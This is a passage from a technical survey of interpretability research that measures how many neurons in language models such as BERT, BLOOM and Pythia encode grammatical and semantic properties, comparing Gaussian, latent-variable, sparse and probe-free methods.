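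In the two-neuron example, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If the word is plural, −log₂ of the probability of "plural" is 0.45 with the first neuron and 0.18 with both, so the word contributes 0.55 bits to the estimate with one neuron and 0.82 with two. If the word is singular, the corresponding values are 1.9 and 3.1, so its contribution is negative in both cases. Dividing the average contribution by H(*V*) gives normalised mutual information, which was about 0 for Latin, on a scale where 0 means the neurons provide no information about the label and 1 means they determine it completely.

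### The result for 36 languages

The words came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues took each word's representation from the final layer of multilingual BERT. For comparison, they also used fastText, an older model that gives a word the same 300 numbers in every sentence.

Averaged over languages and properties, about 35 of BERT's output dimensions and about 10 of fastText's dimensions held most of the information the search could find. With two dimensions, the normalised mutual information for fastText was 0.306, roughly twice that for BERT. With 50 dimensions, the gap between them was 0.053. The researchers concluded that fastText concentrates grammatical information more than BERT does. The difference is clear in the number of dimensions, but much smaller as a share of each representation, at 4.6% for BERT and 3.3%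 for fastText.

The figures of 35 and 10 mark roughly where the average curve flattens out. They do not come from a fixed accuracy threshold like the half-point that Durrani and colleagues allowed. The search always selected 50 dimensions, and accuracy with those 50 was almost the same as with the full representation, so selecting more could have improved accuracy only a little.

Individual results also varied widely around the average. In English, two of BERT's output dimensions were enough to separate most present-tense verbs from past-tense ones. Information was generally less concentrated in BERT than in fastText, but in the Indic languages, such as Hindi, BERT's best two dimensions held more information than fastText's best two.

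The properties studied here are all grammatical. They include number, tense, case, person and mood, and the two closest to meaning are animacy and gender. Animacy affects word endings in languages such as Czech and Russian, and it mostly separates living beings from things. It is still a grammatical class, though, and Russian grammar treats "doll" as animate. Gender matches sex for many words for people but is mostly arbitrary for objects. In Russian, for example, "table" is masculine and "lamp" is feminine.

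With 50 dimensions, fastText encoded every property better than BERT except animacy, gender and number. Three properties are too few to show that BERT is better at encoding those closest to meaning. The study also gives no separate sufficient set for animacy or gender, so neither property provides a count that could serve as an estimate for meaning.

### When neurons do not follow a bell curve

The Gaussian probe can overlook informative neurons whose values have a different distribution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two fastText dimensions that together are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese, but their values do not look Gaussian. The Gaussian search had not favoured this pair, and the researchers found it only by fitting a different kind of distribution.

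For grammatical case, the estimated mutual information in several languages rose and then fell as the search added more neurons. The true value cannot fall, because a probe can always ignore an added neuron. The researchers therefore reported the highest estimate from any subset of the selected neurons. This figure is still a valid lower bound, but the true amount of information may be higher.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested how well the Gaussian probe selects neurons. They used 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 properties and three layers of multilingual BERT. A good score can come from a good ranking or a good probe, so they also paired each probe with a ranking from another method.

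The Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets. Even a linear probe did better with the neurons chosen by the Gaussian search than with the top neurons in its own ranking by weight. For larger sets, the ranking by weight was better. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that this is partly because a greedy search tests every set of one neuron but a shrinking fraction of the possible larger sets, and partly because the Gaussian assumption is inaccurate for some dimensions.

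In some combinations, the Gaussian probe's accuracy fell as it received more neurons, sometimes below that of always guessing the most common label. Where the probe did well, part of its accuracy came from memorising words. The evidence therefore supports using the method to find a handful of informative neurons more strongly than using it to decide exactly where a set of several dozen should end.

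### The latent-variable probe

Stańczak and colleagues avoided the Gaussian assumption. They trained one linear probe on many random sets of neurons, replacing the values of all the other neurons with zero each time. The same weights then work reasonably well for any set, so a greedy search can use the probe without retraining it.

In their model, the set *C* is a latent variable, which means a quantity that affects the prediction but that nobody observes. In principle, training should maximise the probability of the correct labels added up over all possible sets. BERT's output has 2⁷⁶⁸ of them, so the researchers maximised a lower bound instead. For one word with label π, it is

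$$\log \sum_{C} p_\theta(\pi, C \mid h) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{C \sim q_\phi}\left[\log p_\theta(\pi, C \mid h)\right] + \mathrm{H}(q_\phi)$$

The distribution *q* determines how often each set comes up in training, and its parameters φ are learned along with the probe's weights θ. The first term on the right is the average score over sets drawn from *q*, which the researchers estimated from five random sets at a time. It is higher when *q* favours sets that predict the label well. The second term is the entropy of *q*, which is larger when *q* spreads its probability over many sets, so it discourages training from settling on just one.

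Stańczak and colleagues compared two forms of *q*. In Poisson sampling, each neuron has a weight *w* and is included during training with probability *w*/(1 + *w*), independently of the others. If three neurons have weights 3, 1 and 1, the first is in the set 75% of the time and each of the others 50%. The set can have any size from zero to three.

Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the size of the set, with every size equally likely, and then draws a set of that size with probability proportional to the product of its neurons' weights. If the size is two in the same example, the three possible pairs have products of 3, 3 and 1. Each of the two pairs that contain the first neuron therefore has probability 3/7, and the remaining pair has probability 1/7.

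The choice between Poisson and conditional Poisson sampling matters most for small sets. If all 768 dimensions had a weight of 1, Poisson sampling would usually select about 384 of them and almost never only ten. Under conditional Poisson sampling, sets of ten are as common as sets of 384. The probe is therefore trained more often on the set sizes that matter for finding a small sufficient set.

### How the probes compare

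Stańczak and colleagues tested the probes on 29 language-property pairs, such as Polish animacy and English tense. The languages were Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian, and the properties were again all grammatical. For each pair, they drew 100 random sets of each size from multilingual BERT's output dimensions. The table gives the average normalised mutual information.

| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
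|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear, trained only on all neurons | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

A negative value means that the probe's probabilities were worse than using the overall frequency of each label. The Gaussian probe's values are low despite its high accuracy (80% with 50 random dimensions and 88% with 250) because its probabilities are overconfident. When the probe gives a word's correct label a probability of one in a million, that word adds about 20 bits to the total loss. If this happens for one word in 20, the average loss rises by about one bit, even if the probe gets every other word right. So the Gaussian probe may choose labels well but be useless for measuring how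 much information a large set of dimensions contains.

When the researchers chose dimensions by greedy search instead of at random, the Gaussian probe did slightly better than the conditional Poisson probe with few dimensions. With more dimensions, both latent-variable probes did far better than the Gaussian. The result for few dimensions agrees with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that the Gaussian method is strongest for small sets.

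The latent-variable probe uses the same weights for every set of neurons, which lowers its scores. On six of the 29 pairs, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each set. With random sets of 50 neurons, the separate probes reached 0.36 and the conditional Poisson probe 0.21. A shared probe therefore underestimates the information in a small set, so a neuron count based on it may be too high.

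The study shows that the number of neurons needed depends on the language, though it gives no new average to compare with 35. For gender, the information rose more slowly in Polish and Russian than in Arabic and Portuguese as the search added dimensions. Polish and Russian have three genders and the other two languages have two, so the label itself is harder to predict. A neuron count for gender therefore partly reflects how many genders the language has.

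### Whether different languages use the same neurons

If the search selects the same neurons for a property in several languages, that is some evidence that the selection reflects how the model works rather than accidents of one dataset. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, looked for such overlap using the Poisson version of the latent-variable probe on 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. They selected the 50 most informative output dimensions for each language and category, and kept all forms of a word in the same data split so that the probe could not succeed by memorising words. The models were multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa.

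On average, two languages shared about ten of their top 50 dimensions (20%), while two random sets of 50 out of 768 would share about three. For each category, the researchers also counted the language pairs that shared more dimensions than chance would explain.

| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
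| Animacy | 28 | 14% | 57% | 32% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

The two categories closest to meaning do not consistently stand out. Animacy has the highest share in XLM-R base, but that figure is based on only 28 pairs, and nearly all the languages in the sample that mark animacy are Slavic. Related languages generally shared more neurons, as did languages with more training data. Categories with many possible values, such as case, tended to have less overlap.

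Stańczak and colleagues also concluded that larger models share fewer neurons between languages, perhaps because they have room to represent languages separately. Most rows of the table fit this, but those for number and part of speech show the opposite.

Two languages that share ten of their top 50 dimensions, an overlap of 20%, have 90 distinct dimensions between them, so the total for a category in a multilingual model can be much larger than the count for one language. But the low overlap may instead come from the search, if many neurons carry the same information and the search picks among them more or less arbitrarily. Antverg and Belinkov's results give this some support. When they ranked neurons by the difference in average activation between labels, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 for grammatical number, against 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian search, by contrast,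 rarely selected the same neurons across languages.

The most recent paper we found that uses the latent-variable probe is *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024). It applies the probe to saved versions of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, at three sizes from 560 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The labels were again grammatical, and the main experiments used number, gender and part of speech.

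This study does include a task about meaning, which is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained each version of BLOOM on English examples, then tested it in other languages. Pairs of languages that shared more neurons for grammar tended to have better results, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.72 depending on the model's size. For part-of-speech tagging, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.64.

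Two of the three models each had one saved version with almost no overlap between languages. Those versions also scored near chance on the tasks in other languages and worse than usual in English, so something had gone wrong with them generally. They would produce a correlation between overlap and performance even if neither caused the other, so the correlation does not show that the grammatical neurons carry sentence meaning.

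*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) provides direct evidence of overlap for meaning, using a different method. Riemenschneider and Frank took 200 word senses from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, including senses of "earthquake" and "joy". For each sense, they collected sentences with and without it and machine-translated them into the other languages. They then scored every hidden neuron in BLOOM separately by how well its activation could be used to distinguish the two groups.

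In the 560-million-parameter model, any two languages shared about 83, or one sixth, of their top 500 neurons for a sense. The model has roughly 98,000 hidden neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share two or three. The overlap exceeds chance by much more than it did for the grammatical categories, although the type of neuron and the selection method also differ.

The overlap was weak early in training and much stronger later, and it was concentrated in the middle layers. The first layers contained many high-scoring neurons, but languages shared few of them, as one would expect if those neurons respond to particular words rather than to their meaning.

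Some of the overlap may instead come from names, numbers and topics, which the sentences share across languages because they are translations of the same English sentences. If the sentences about earthquakes often mention Japan, a neuron for Japan could score well in every language. Riemenschneider and Frank also chose the figure of 500 in advance, so it does not measure how many neurons a word sense needs.

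### The few results for semantic labels

The literature search of work up to 2026 found only one study that applied the Gaussian probe to semantic labels and none that did so with the latent-variable probe. It found no semantic use of either probe from 2024 onwards.

The exception is *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023), which compares six ways of ranking neurons on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. It uses three semantic tags. One is for intersective words, such as "red" (a red car is both red and a car) but not "former" (a former president is not a president). The other two are for present tense and for events without a tense, so they depend partly on grammar.

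Fan and colleagues took the top 10, 30 and 50 output dimensions from each method and scored their agreement with a combined ranking from the other methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not measure how many neurons a tag needs. For semantic tags in BERT, the Gaussian probe scored between 0.22 and 0.26 in the three layers they tested. Random selections scored below 0.02, and the elastic net method that ranks neurons by weight scored between 0.39 and 0.54. For parts of speech, the Gaussian probe scored lower, between 0.15 and 0.18.

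The Gaussian search therefore selects some of the same neurons as other methods, but mostly different ones. Fan and colleagues take this as a reason to investigate the method further, though its selections are not necessarily poor. A greedy search avoids neurons that duplicate each other, while a method that scores neurons one at a time can rank several duplicates near the top. Two quite different sets could therefore predict the same tag equally well.

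A search over sets of neurons has also found that very few dimensions can be enough for tasks about meaning, but in models trained specifically for those tasks. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) took versions of BERT trained on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and looked for two or three output dimensions that could replace the full set. Most of the tasks concern meaning, such as whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. The best three dimensions performed nearly as well as all of them on every task except MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Two dimensions were enough for every task except MNLI and CoLA, a test of grammar.

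These sets are far smaller than the 35 dimensions for a grammatical property, but the comparison is unfair because training on a task with two possible answers encourages BERT to reduce everything it has computed about a sentence to a single choice, which a couple of numbers can easily hold. The result shows how compactly a model can store an answer after being trained on the question. A general-purpose representation has to keep many different meanings available at once, and may need many more dimensions for each.

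## Comparing activations between meanings without a trained probe

Researchers can also rank neurons without training a probe, by comparing each neuron's activations on inputs that differ in meaning. If a neuron averages 3 on sentences about rivers and 0 on sentences about money, it is associated with that difference. These methods have produced some of the smallest figures in the field for the share of neurons that carry a meaning, including a median of seven units for a word sense in a model with more than 221,000.

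### Ranking neurons by their average activations

The simplest method is Probeless, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced alongside their tests of the linear and Gaussian rankings. For each label *z*, they average the representations of all the words with that label, which gives a mean vector *q(z)*. They then add up the absolute differences between the means for every pair of labels:

$$r = \sum_{z,z' \in Z} \lvert q(z) - q(z') \rvert$$

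The result *r* contains one score per neuron, and the neuron with the highest score ranks first. The method is very fast because it only computes averages and sorts the scores.

Suppose the labels are people, places and organisations, and three neurons have the following averages. The last column counts each pair of labels once.

| Neuron | People | Places | Organisations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
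| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

Probeless ranks neuron 1 first and neuron 3 last, but this order could be wrong. If neuron 1's activations have a standard deviation of 20 within each label, a difference of 4 between averages is almost useless for classifying a word. If neuron 2's activations have a standard deviation of only 0.1, neuron 2 alone identifies the label nearly every time. Neuron 3 could also be informative. If its activation stays close to 2 for people but ranges from −8 to 12 for places and organisations, a value of 10 rules out a person.

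One remedy is to divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the labels, a measure called Cohen's *d*. For people and places, *d* is 0.2 for neuron 1 and 10 for neuron 2, so neuron 2 now ranks first. Neuron 3 still scores zero because its averages are equal. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) ranked neurons this way to find differences between original and AI-written prose, which are more about style than meaning.

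Probeless also misses information that exists only in combinations of neurons. Sajjad and colleagues note that all methods that score neurons one at a time have this limit. For example, two neurons might each be either 1 or −1, with equal values for one sense of "bank" and opposite values for the other. Each neuron averages 0 for both senses and so scores zero, although the pair determines the sense. A Gaussian probe could detect this pair, and neuron 3 as well.

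With many labels, the sum favours neurons that divide the labels into large groups, so a neuron specific to one meaning can rank far below them. A neuron whose average is higher by 1 for one of 73 semantic tags scores 72, while one whose average is higher by 1 for 36 of the tags scores 36 × 37 = 1,332. Fan and colleagues avoid this by ranking the neurons separately for each concept, using the average for words with the concept minus the average for all other words.

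Another method, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, measures how well a neuron's high activations coincide with a concept. It marks the words on which the neuron exceeds a threshold, then divides the number of marked words that express the concept by the number of words that are marked, express the concept, or both. If a neuron exceeds its threshold on 10 words, 20 words name cities, and 8 words meet both conditions, the score is 8/22, or 0.36. Unlike a difference in averages, this score falls whenever the neuron also responds strongly to something else.

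How much the averages leave out depends on how the activations are distributed. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined the output dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B on texts labelled by topic, sentiment or emotion. Depending on the dataset, 91% to nearly 100% of the dimensions had activations close to a bell curve within a label. An average is a reasonable summary of such a distribution, but it omits the width, which can differ between labels even when the average is the same.

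Antverg and Belinkov tested Probeless only on grammatical categories. Its top-ranked neurons usually predicted labels less well than those ranked highest by probes, but it was better at finding neurons the model uses. The formula doesn't set a cutoff, so the ranking doesn't show how many neurons to count.

### Expert units for words and their senses

Researchers can count the neurons that carry a meaning if they set a standard that each neuron has to meet alone. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treated every unit in a model as a detector for a concept and called the good detectors expert units. They measured the outputs of four linear layers in each transformer block, two in the attention module and two in the feed-forward block. The feed-forward block's hidden neurons, measured before the nonlinearity, make up four ninths of these units.

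To score a unit, they took its highest activation anywhere in each sentence and sorted the sentences from highest to lowest. A perfect detector puts every sentence with the concept ahead of every sentence without it. The score is average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \frac{j}{r_j}$$

Here *P* is the number of sentences with the concept, and *r_j* is the position of the *j*-th of them in the sorted list. If three sentences mention birds and rank first, second and fourth by a unit's activation, the unit's score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. A random ranking gives a score of about the share of sentences that have the concept. Because the sorting runs from high to low, the method misses units whose activation drops when the concept is present.

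Suau and colleagues tested ten models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLM families on 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences containing the concept and a similar number without it. For 1,344 "sense" concepts, the positive sentences contained a word used in a particular sense, and the negative ones did not contain the word. For the other 297, called "homograph" concepts, both groups contained the same word with different meanings, such as "lead" the metal and "lead" in a race.

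In RoBERTa-large, the best unit for almost every sense concept scored above 0.90. At a threshold of 0.95, the median concept had seven expert units, or 0.0032% of the model's 221,184 units, and most concepts had fewer than 50. The models did much worse on homographs. At a threshold of 0.985, none of the ten models had an expert unit for more than 17 of the 297 homographs, or 5.7%.

Because of this difference, the median of seven may mostly reflect word recognition. A unit that detects the word "bird" in any sense would get a perfect score on a sense concept, because the negative sentences never contain the word. The positions of the experts support this explanation. Early layers had experts for more of the sense concepts than deep layers did, while the first blocks had experts for few of the homographs, which a model can tell apart only from context. Most homographs, which are the harder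 test of meaning, had no expert, and Suau and colleagues suggest that they may need a set of units instead of a single one.

The count also differs from the number of units a probe needs to predict the concept. Each of the seven units detects the concept almost perfectly on its own, so a probe might need only one. A concept with 50 experts is easier to read from the model than a concept with one. If no unit reaches 0.95, the count is zero, but a probe might still predict the concept accurately from several weaker units.

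### Sentence pairs that differ in one property

If sentences with a concept also differ from the others in topic or length, a neuron that seems to respond to the concept may be responding to one of those differences instead. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, tried to prevent this by using pairs of nearly identical sentences. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write 1,000 pairs for each of nine properties, and added 1,000 pairs of unrelated sentences as a control. They represented each sentence by averaging the final-layer outputs of all its tokens in BERT, GPT-2 or MPNet, a 2020 model related to BERT.

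They then scored each output dimension in three ways. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the 1,000 differences between paired sentences, ranks them by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. A total far from what chance would give means that the dimension shifts consistently in one direction, and results in a low *p*-value. Karwa and Singh also calculated the mutual information between the dimension's value, sorted into ten bins, and the sentence's position in its pair. Finally, recursive feature elimination trains a linear classifier repeatedly and drops the dimensions with the smallest weights until 20 remain. After rescaling each result to run from 0 to 1, Karwa and Singh combined them into an importance score:

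$$\mathrm{EDI} = 0.6\,(-\log p) + 0.2\,M + 0.2\,R$$

*M* is the mutual information, and *R* is the size of the dimension's weight in the final classifier, or zero if the dimension was dropped. A fifth of the score therefore comes from a trained probe.

The heavy weight on the *p*-value is questionable because the test measures consistency more than size. A dimension that rises by 0.01 in every pair gets the lowest possible *p*-value, and so does one that rises by 10. But if the first dimension also varies by 1 from sentence to sentence for other reasons, nobody could use it to classify an individual sentence.

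To find out how many dimensions mattered, Karwa and Singh trained a linear classifier on the top-scoring dimension, then added one more at a time until it reached 95% of the accuracy achieved with all dimensions. The table shows the counts.

| Property | About | Example | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | meaning | is red / could be red | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Polarity | meaning | passed / failed | 8 | 28 | 6 |
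| Quantity | meaning | two / several | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Negation | meaning | is / is not | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Intensifier | meaning | easy / surprisingly easy | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Synonym | meaning | calming / soothing | 392 | 26 | 7 |
| Tense | grammar | flows / flowed | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Definiteness | grammar | the bird / a bird | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Voice | grammar | won / was won by | 30 | 1 | 263 |

Apart from synonyms, the semantic properties needed 4 to 19 of BERT's 768 output dimensions, or 0.5% to 2.5%, and the grammatical ones needed 11 to 30. The tendency for semantic properties to need fewer dimensions doesn't hold in the other models. In GPT-2, voice needed one dimension and polarity needed 28. In MPNet, intensifiers needed 347 and definiteness needed one.

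The synonym counts don't estimate how many dimensions encode synonymy. Either of two synonyms could come first in a pair, so the classifier had no meaningful label to learn, as Karwa and Singh acknowledge. It was still right 74% of the time when it used all of BERT's dimensions, which suggests that Gemini tended to put certain words first. The figure of 392 therefore measures how hard that tendency was to detect.

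Even some of the valid semantic labels depend on particular words. Every negated sentence contains "not" or a similar word, so a classifier can succeed by detecting that word without detecting the reversed meaning. Polarity, which needed 6 to 28 dimensions across the three models, is a better test because its pairs use many different antonyms. But the second sentence in a pair usually expresses something negative, so the classifier may be detecting a negative tone instead of opposition.

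Sentence length is another possible shortcut. "The team won the game" has five words, and its passive version has seven. Negation and intensifiers also add words. Averaging over tokens makes length easy to detect, because anything that all sentences share, such as a full stop, contributes less to the average in a longer sentence. In GPT-2, the top 25 dimensions for intensifiers separated active from passive sentences with 99% accuracy. Intensifiers and the passive have little in common except that both make a sentence longer, so the one dimension counted for voice in GPT-2 may encode length instead.

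Dimensions chosen for other properties also worked surprisingly well in BERT. The top 25 for tense identified negated sentences with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 99.25% for all dimensions, even though the ten highest-scoring dimensions for tense and the ten for negation do not overlap. The top 25 from the control pairs reached 91.5% for tense, although those pairs were unrelated sentences and the selection was therefore close to arbitrary. The 100 lowest-scoring dimensions did much worse, with accuracies between 46% and 64% across the nine properties. Many dimensions beyond the 11 counted for negation may therefore also carry information about it.

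### Whether the selected neurons respond to anything else

A unit can score high for more than one concept. Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of RoBERTa's units for each concept and measured how much these sets overlapped. "Chair" as a seat and "table" as furniture shared about 63% of their units, while random sets would share about 1%. The concepts closest to "chair" as a professorship included "fellow" and "director", and "chair" as a seat was not among the top five. These broader sets therefore reflect meaning as well as the word, but many of their units respond to several related concepts.

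Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models from 2023. They compared the overlap between concepts' expert units with people's ratings of how similar the concepts are. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.79, close to the 0.84 between people. Of the units that were experts for all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal". When they paired "animal" with random concepts instead, the figure was 0.6%. The published version, *ExpertLens* (2026), also found that expert units matched human judgements better than the features of sparse autoencoders did.

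These experts had to meet a much lower threshold than the 0.95 used by Suau and colleagues. The correlation was highest at a threshold of 0.5, where random sorting would give about 0.29, so many of the units are weak detectors. Larger models had more experts per concept, even as a share of their units. A larger share may only mean that more units can detect a concept, not that the concept requires more of the model.

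The amount of overlap also depends on how researchers select the neurons. In GPT-2, Haider and colleagues found that positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their top output dimensions. But they ranked dimensions by activation on one class at a time, so a dimension that is always high would be near the top for both. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found that the hidden neurons selected for five personality traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct overlapped far less than chance. They scored each neuron by how well it separated one trait's questionnaire items from those of the other four. A neuron that is most active on extraversion items cannot also be most active on agreeableness items, so this method makes overlap less likely.

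None of these scores establishes that the model depends on the neurons they select. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021), setting a concept's expert units to zero did not reliably remove the concept from the model's text, although forcing the same units to be active could introduce it. One plausible reason is that other units carry the same information, which a method that scores each unit separately cannot determine.

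## Sparse probes on the hidden neurons of large language models

A sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most *k* neurons. Researchers can find out how many neurons the classifier needs by raising *k* until its performance stops improving. Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for more than 100 properties on the hidden neurons of seven language models. They found single neurons that respond to a particular sport, but a probe for false statements kept improving until it had about a thousand neurons.

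### Choosing at most k neurons

For each token *i*, the probe receives the activations *a* of one layer's hidden neurons and a label *y*, which is 1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent. The exact version of the method looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that solve

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i} \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i\,(w \cdot a_i + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_0 \le k$$

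The first term is zero for tokens that the probe classifies correctly with some margin, and grows as its predictions get worse. The second term keeps the weights small. ‖*w*‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights, so the condition at the end allows at most *k* neurons. The elastic net only penalizes using many neurons, whereas this condition sets a hard limit.

Finding the best set is NP-hard here too. For small *k*, Gurnee and colleagues used a cutting-plane algorithm, which solves an easier version of the problem to get a limit on how well any set of *k* neurons could do. It then tightens this limit until it rules out any set better than the best one found.

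The guarantee covers only the neurons the algorithm starts with. To save time, the researchers gave it the 50 neurons whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and stopped it after 60 seconds, often before it had finished. Two neurons that are informative only as a pair would probably not be among those 50.

For larger *k*, they used adaptive thresholding. Like recursive feature elimination, it repeatedly retrains the probe and drops the neurons with the smallest absolute weights until *k* remain.

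### What precision and recall say about one neuron

With *k* = 1, the probe is just a threshold on one neuron, and its errors give a clue about what the neuron responds to. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of the positive tokens that the probe finds. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

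The table shows three invented neurons, tested on 1,000 tokens of which 100 are French.

| What activates the neuron | French tokens found | Other tokens flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| French text and cooking | 95 | 200 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| French nouns | 40 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic, as in the second row, or that it represents something broader than the label. A neuron that responds to all Romance languages would produce similar numbers, so the researcher has to look at the false positives to tell the two apart. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label.

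Precision also depends on which negative examples the researcher includes. If the test text never mentioned cooking, the second neuron would look as precise as the first. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw text. Most of the other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to lower the score.

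### Ten categories of property

The seven models, all from the Pythia family, range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 12,288 to 524,288 hidden neurons. They were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes it easier to compare sizes. The properties fall into ten categories, only some of which are about meaning.

| Category | About | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
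| Facts about people | meaning | 17 | is a journalist |
| Compound words | meaning, but tied to particular words | 21 | "prime factors" |
| Source of the text | topic and style | 9 | patents |
| Natural language | language | 9 | French |
| Programming language | language | 9 | Go |
| Grammatical dependency | grammar | 29 | subject of a verb |
| Morphology | grammar | 22 | past tense |
| Part of speech | grammar | 16 | noun |
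| LaTeX markup | format | 14 | inside a subscript |
| Plain-text features | format | 11 | all capitals |

Of the 157 labels, 67 are grammatical, and only the 38 for people and compound words are clearly related to meaning. The average results are therefore useful for comparing methods of choosing neurons, but not for counting the neurons that carry meaning. The next table gives the F1 score for different numbers of neurons, averaged over models and properties, using the best layer in each case.

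| How the neurons were chosen | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |

The three deliberate methods did almost equally well, although the exact search took about 180 times as long as comparing averages. One well-chosen neuron did better than eight random ones. But eight random neurons still did surprisingly well, so information about these properties extends well beyond the selected sets. The random scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers generally kept only the 1,024 most promising neurons in a layer before training probes.

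### Compound words in the early layers

"Social security" means something different from "social" and "security" separately, but a language model receives it as two tokens and has to combine them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 such compounds. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in it and 8,000 ending in a pair with only one of its words, such as "social" followed by a different word. The probe used the activations at the last token.

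Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and the beginning of "International Covenant". Its strongest activations in ten billion tokens were mostly on a fragment of German words starting with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at its top 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else it responds to.

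Several polysemantic neurons can still identify a phrase together. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for "social security" and "prime factors", a second for "social security" and "credit card", and a third for "social security" and "blood pressure". Their sum is 3 for "social security" and 1 for each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 2 picks out "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer that each responded to many other things, but whose summed activation separated "social security" from almost all other text.

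Word pairs are well suited to this kind of superposition because only one pair can end at any given token. "Credit card" and "blood pressure" never end at the same token, so their activations can't add up to a false signal for "social security". Properties that often occur together would interfere more.

The models' weights also provide indirect evidence of superposition. In a simple mathematical model of superposition, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them inactive when the input is only a partial match. In the Pythia models, this pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the layers, though it could have other causes.

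The probe only has to recognise two adjacent words, such as "social security", to predict the compound-word labels. A neuron could do that without representing what social security is, so these results are better evidence about how models combine words than about how they store the resulting meanings.

### Context neurons in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues expected properties of a whole passage to have dedicated neurons, because these properties affect the prediction of nearly every word and interference would harm many predictions. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and probed for the passage's natural language, programming language or source.

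The researchers found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that were active almost only in French, in Go code or in US patents. A neuron that responds to French nouns could also have a high average activation in French passages, so they checked the activations token by token. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model responded to "return" in Go but not in other programming languages, which suggests that such neurons help disambiguate words that occur in several contexts.

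Some of these neurons don't carry meaning in the sense of a semantic label. A French neuron, for example, distinguishes a French sentence from its English translation, even though the two have the same meaning. The patent neuron is closer to a topic neuron, but patents also have a distinctive style.

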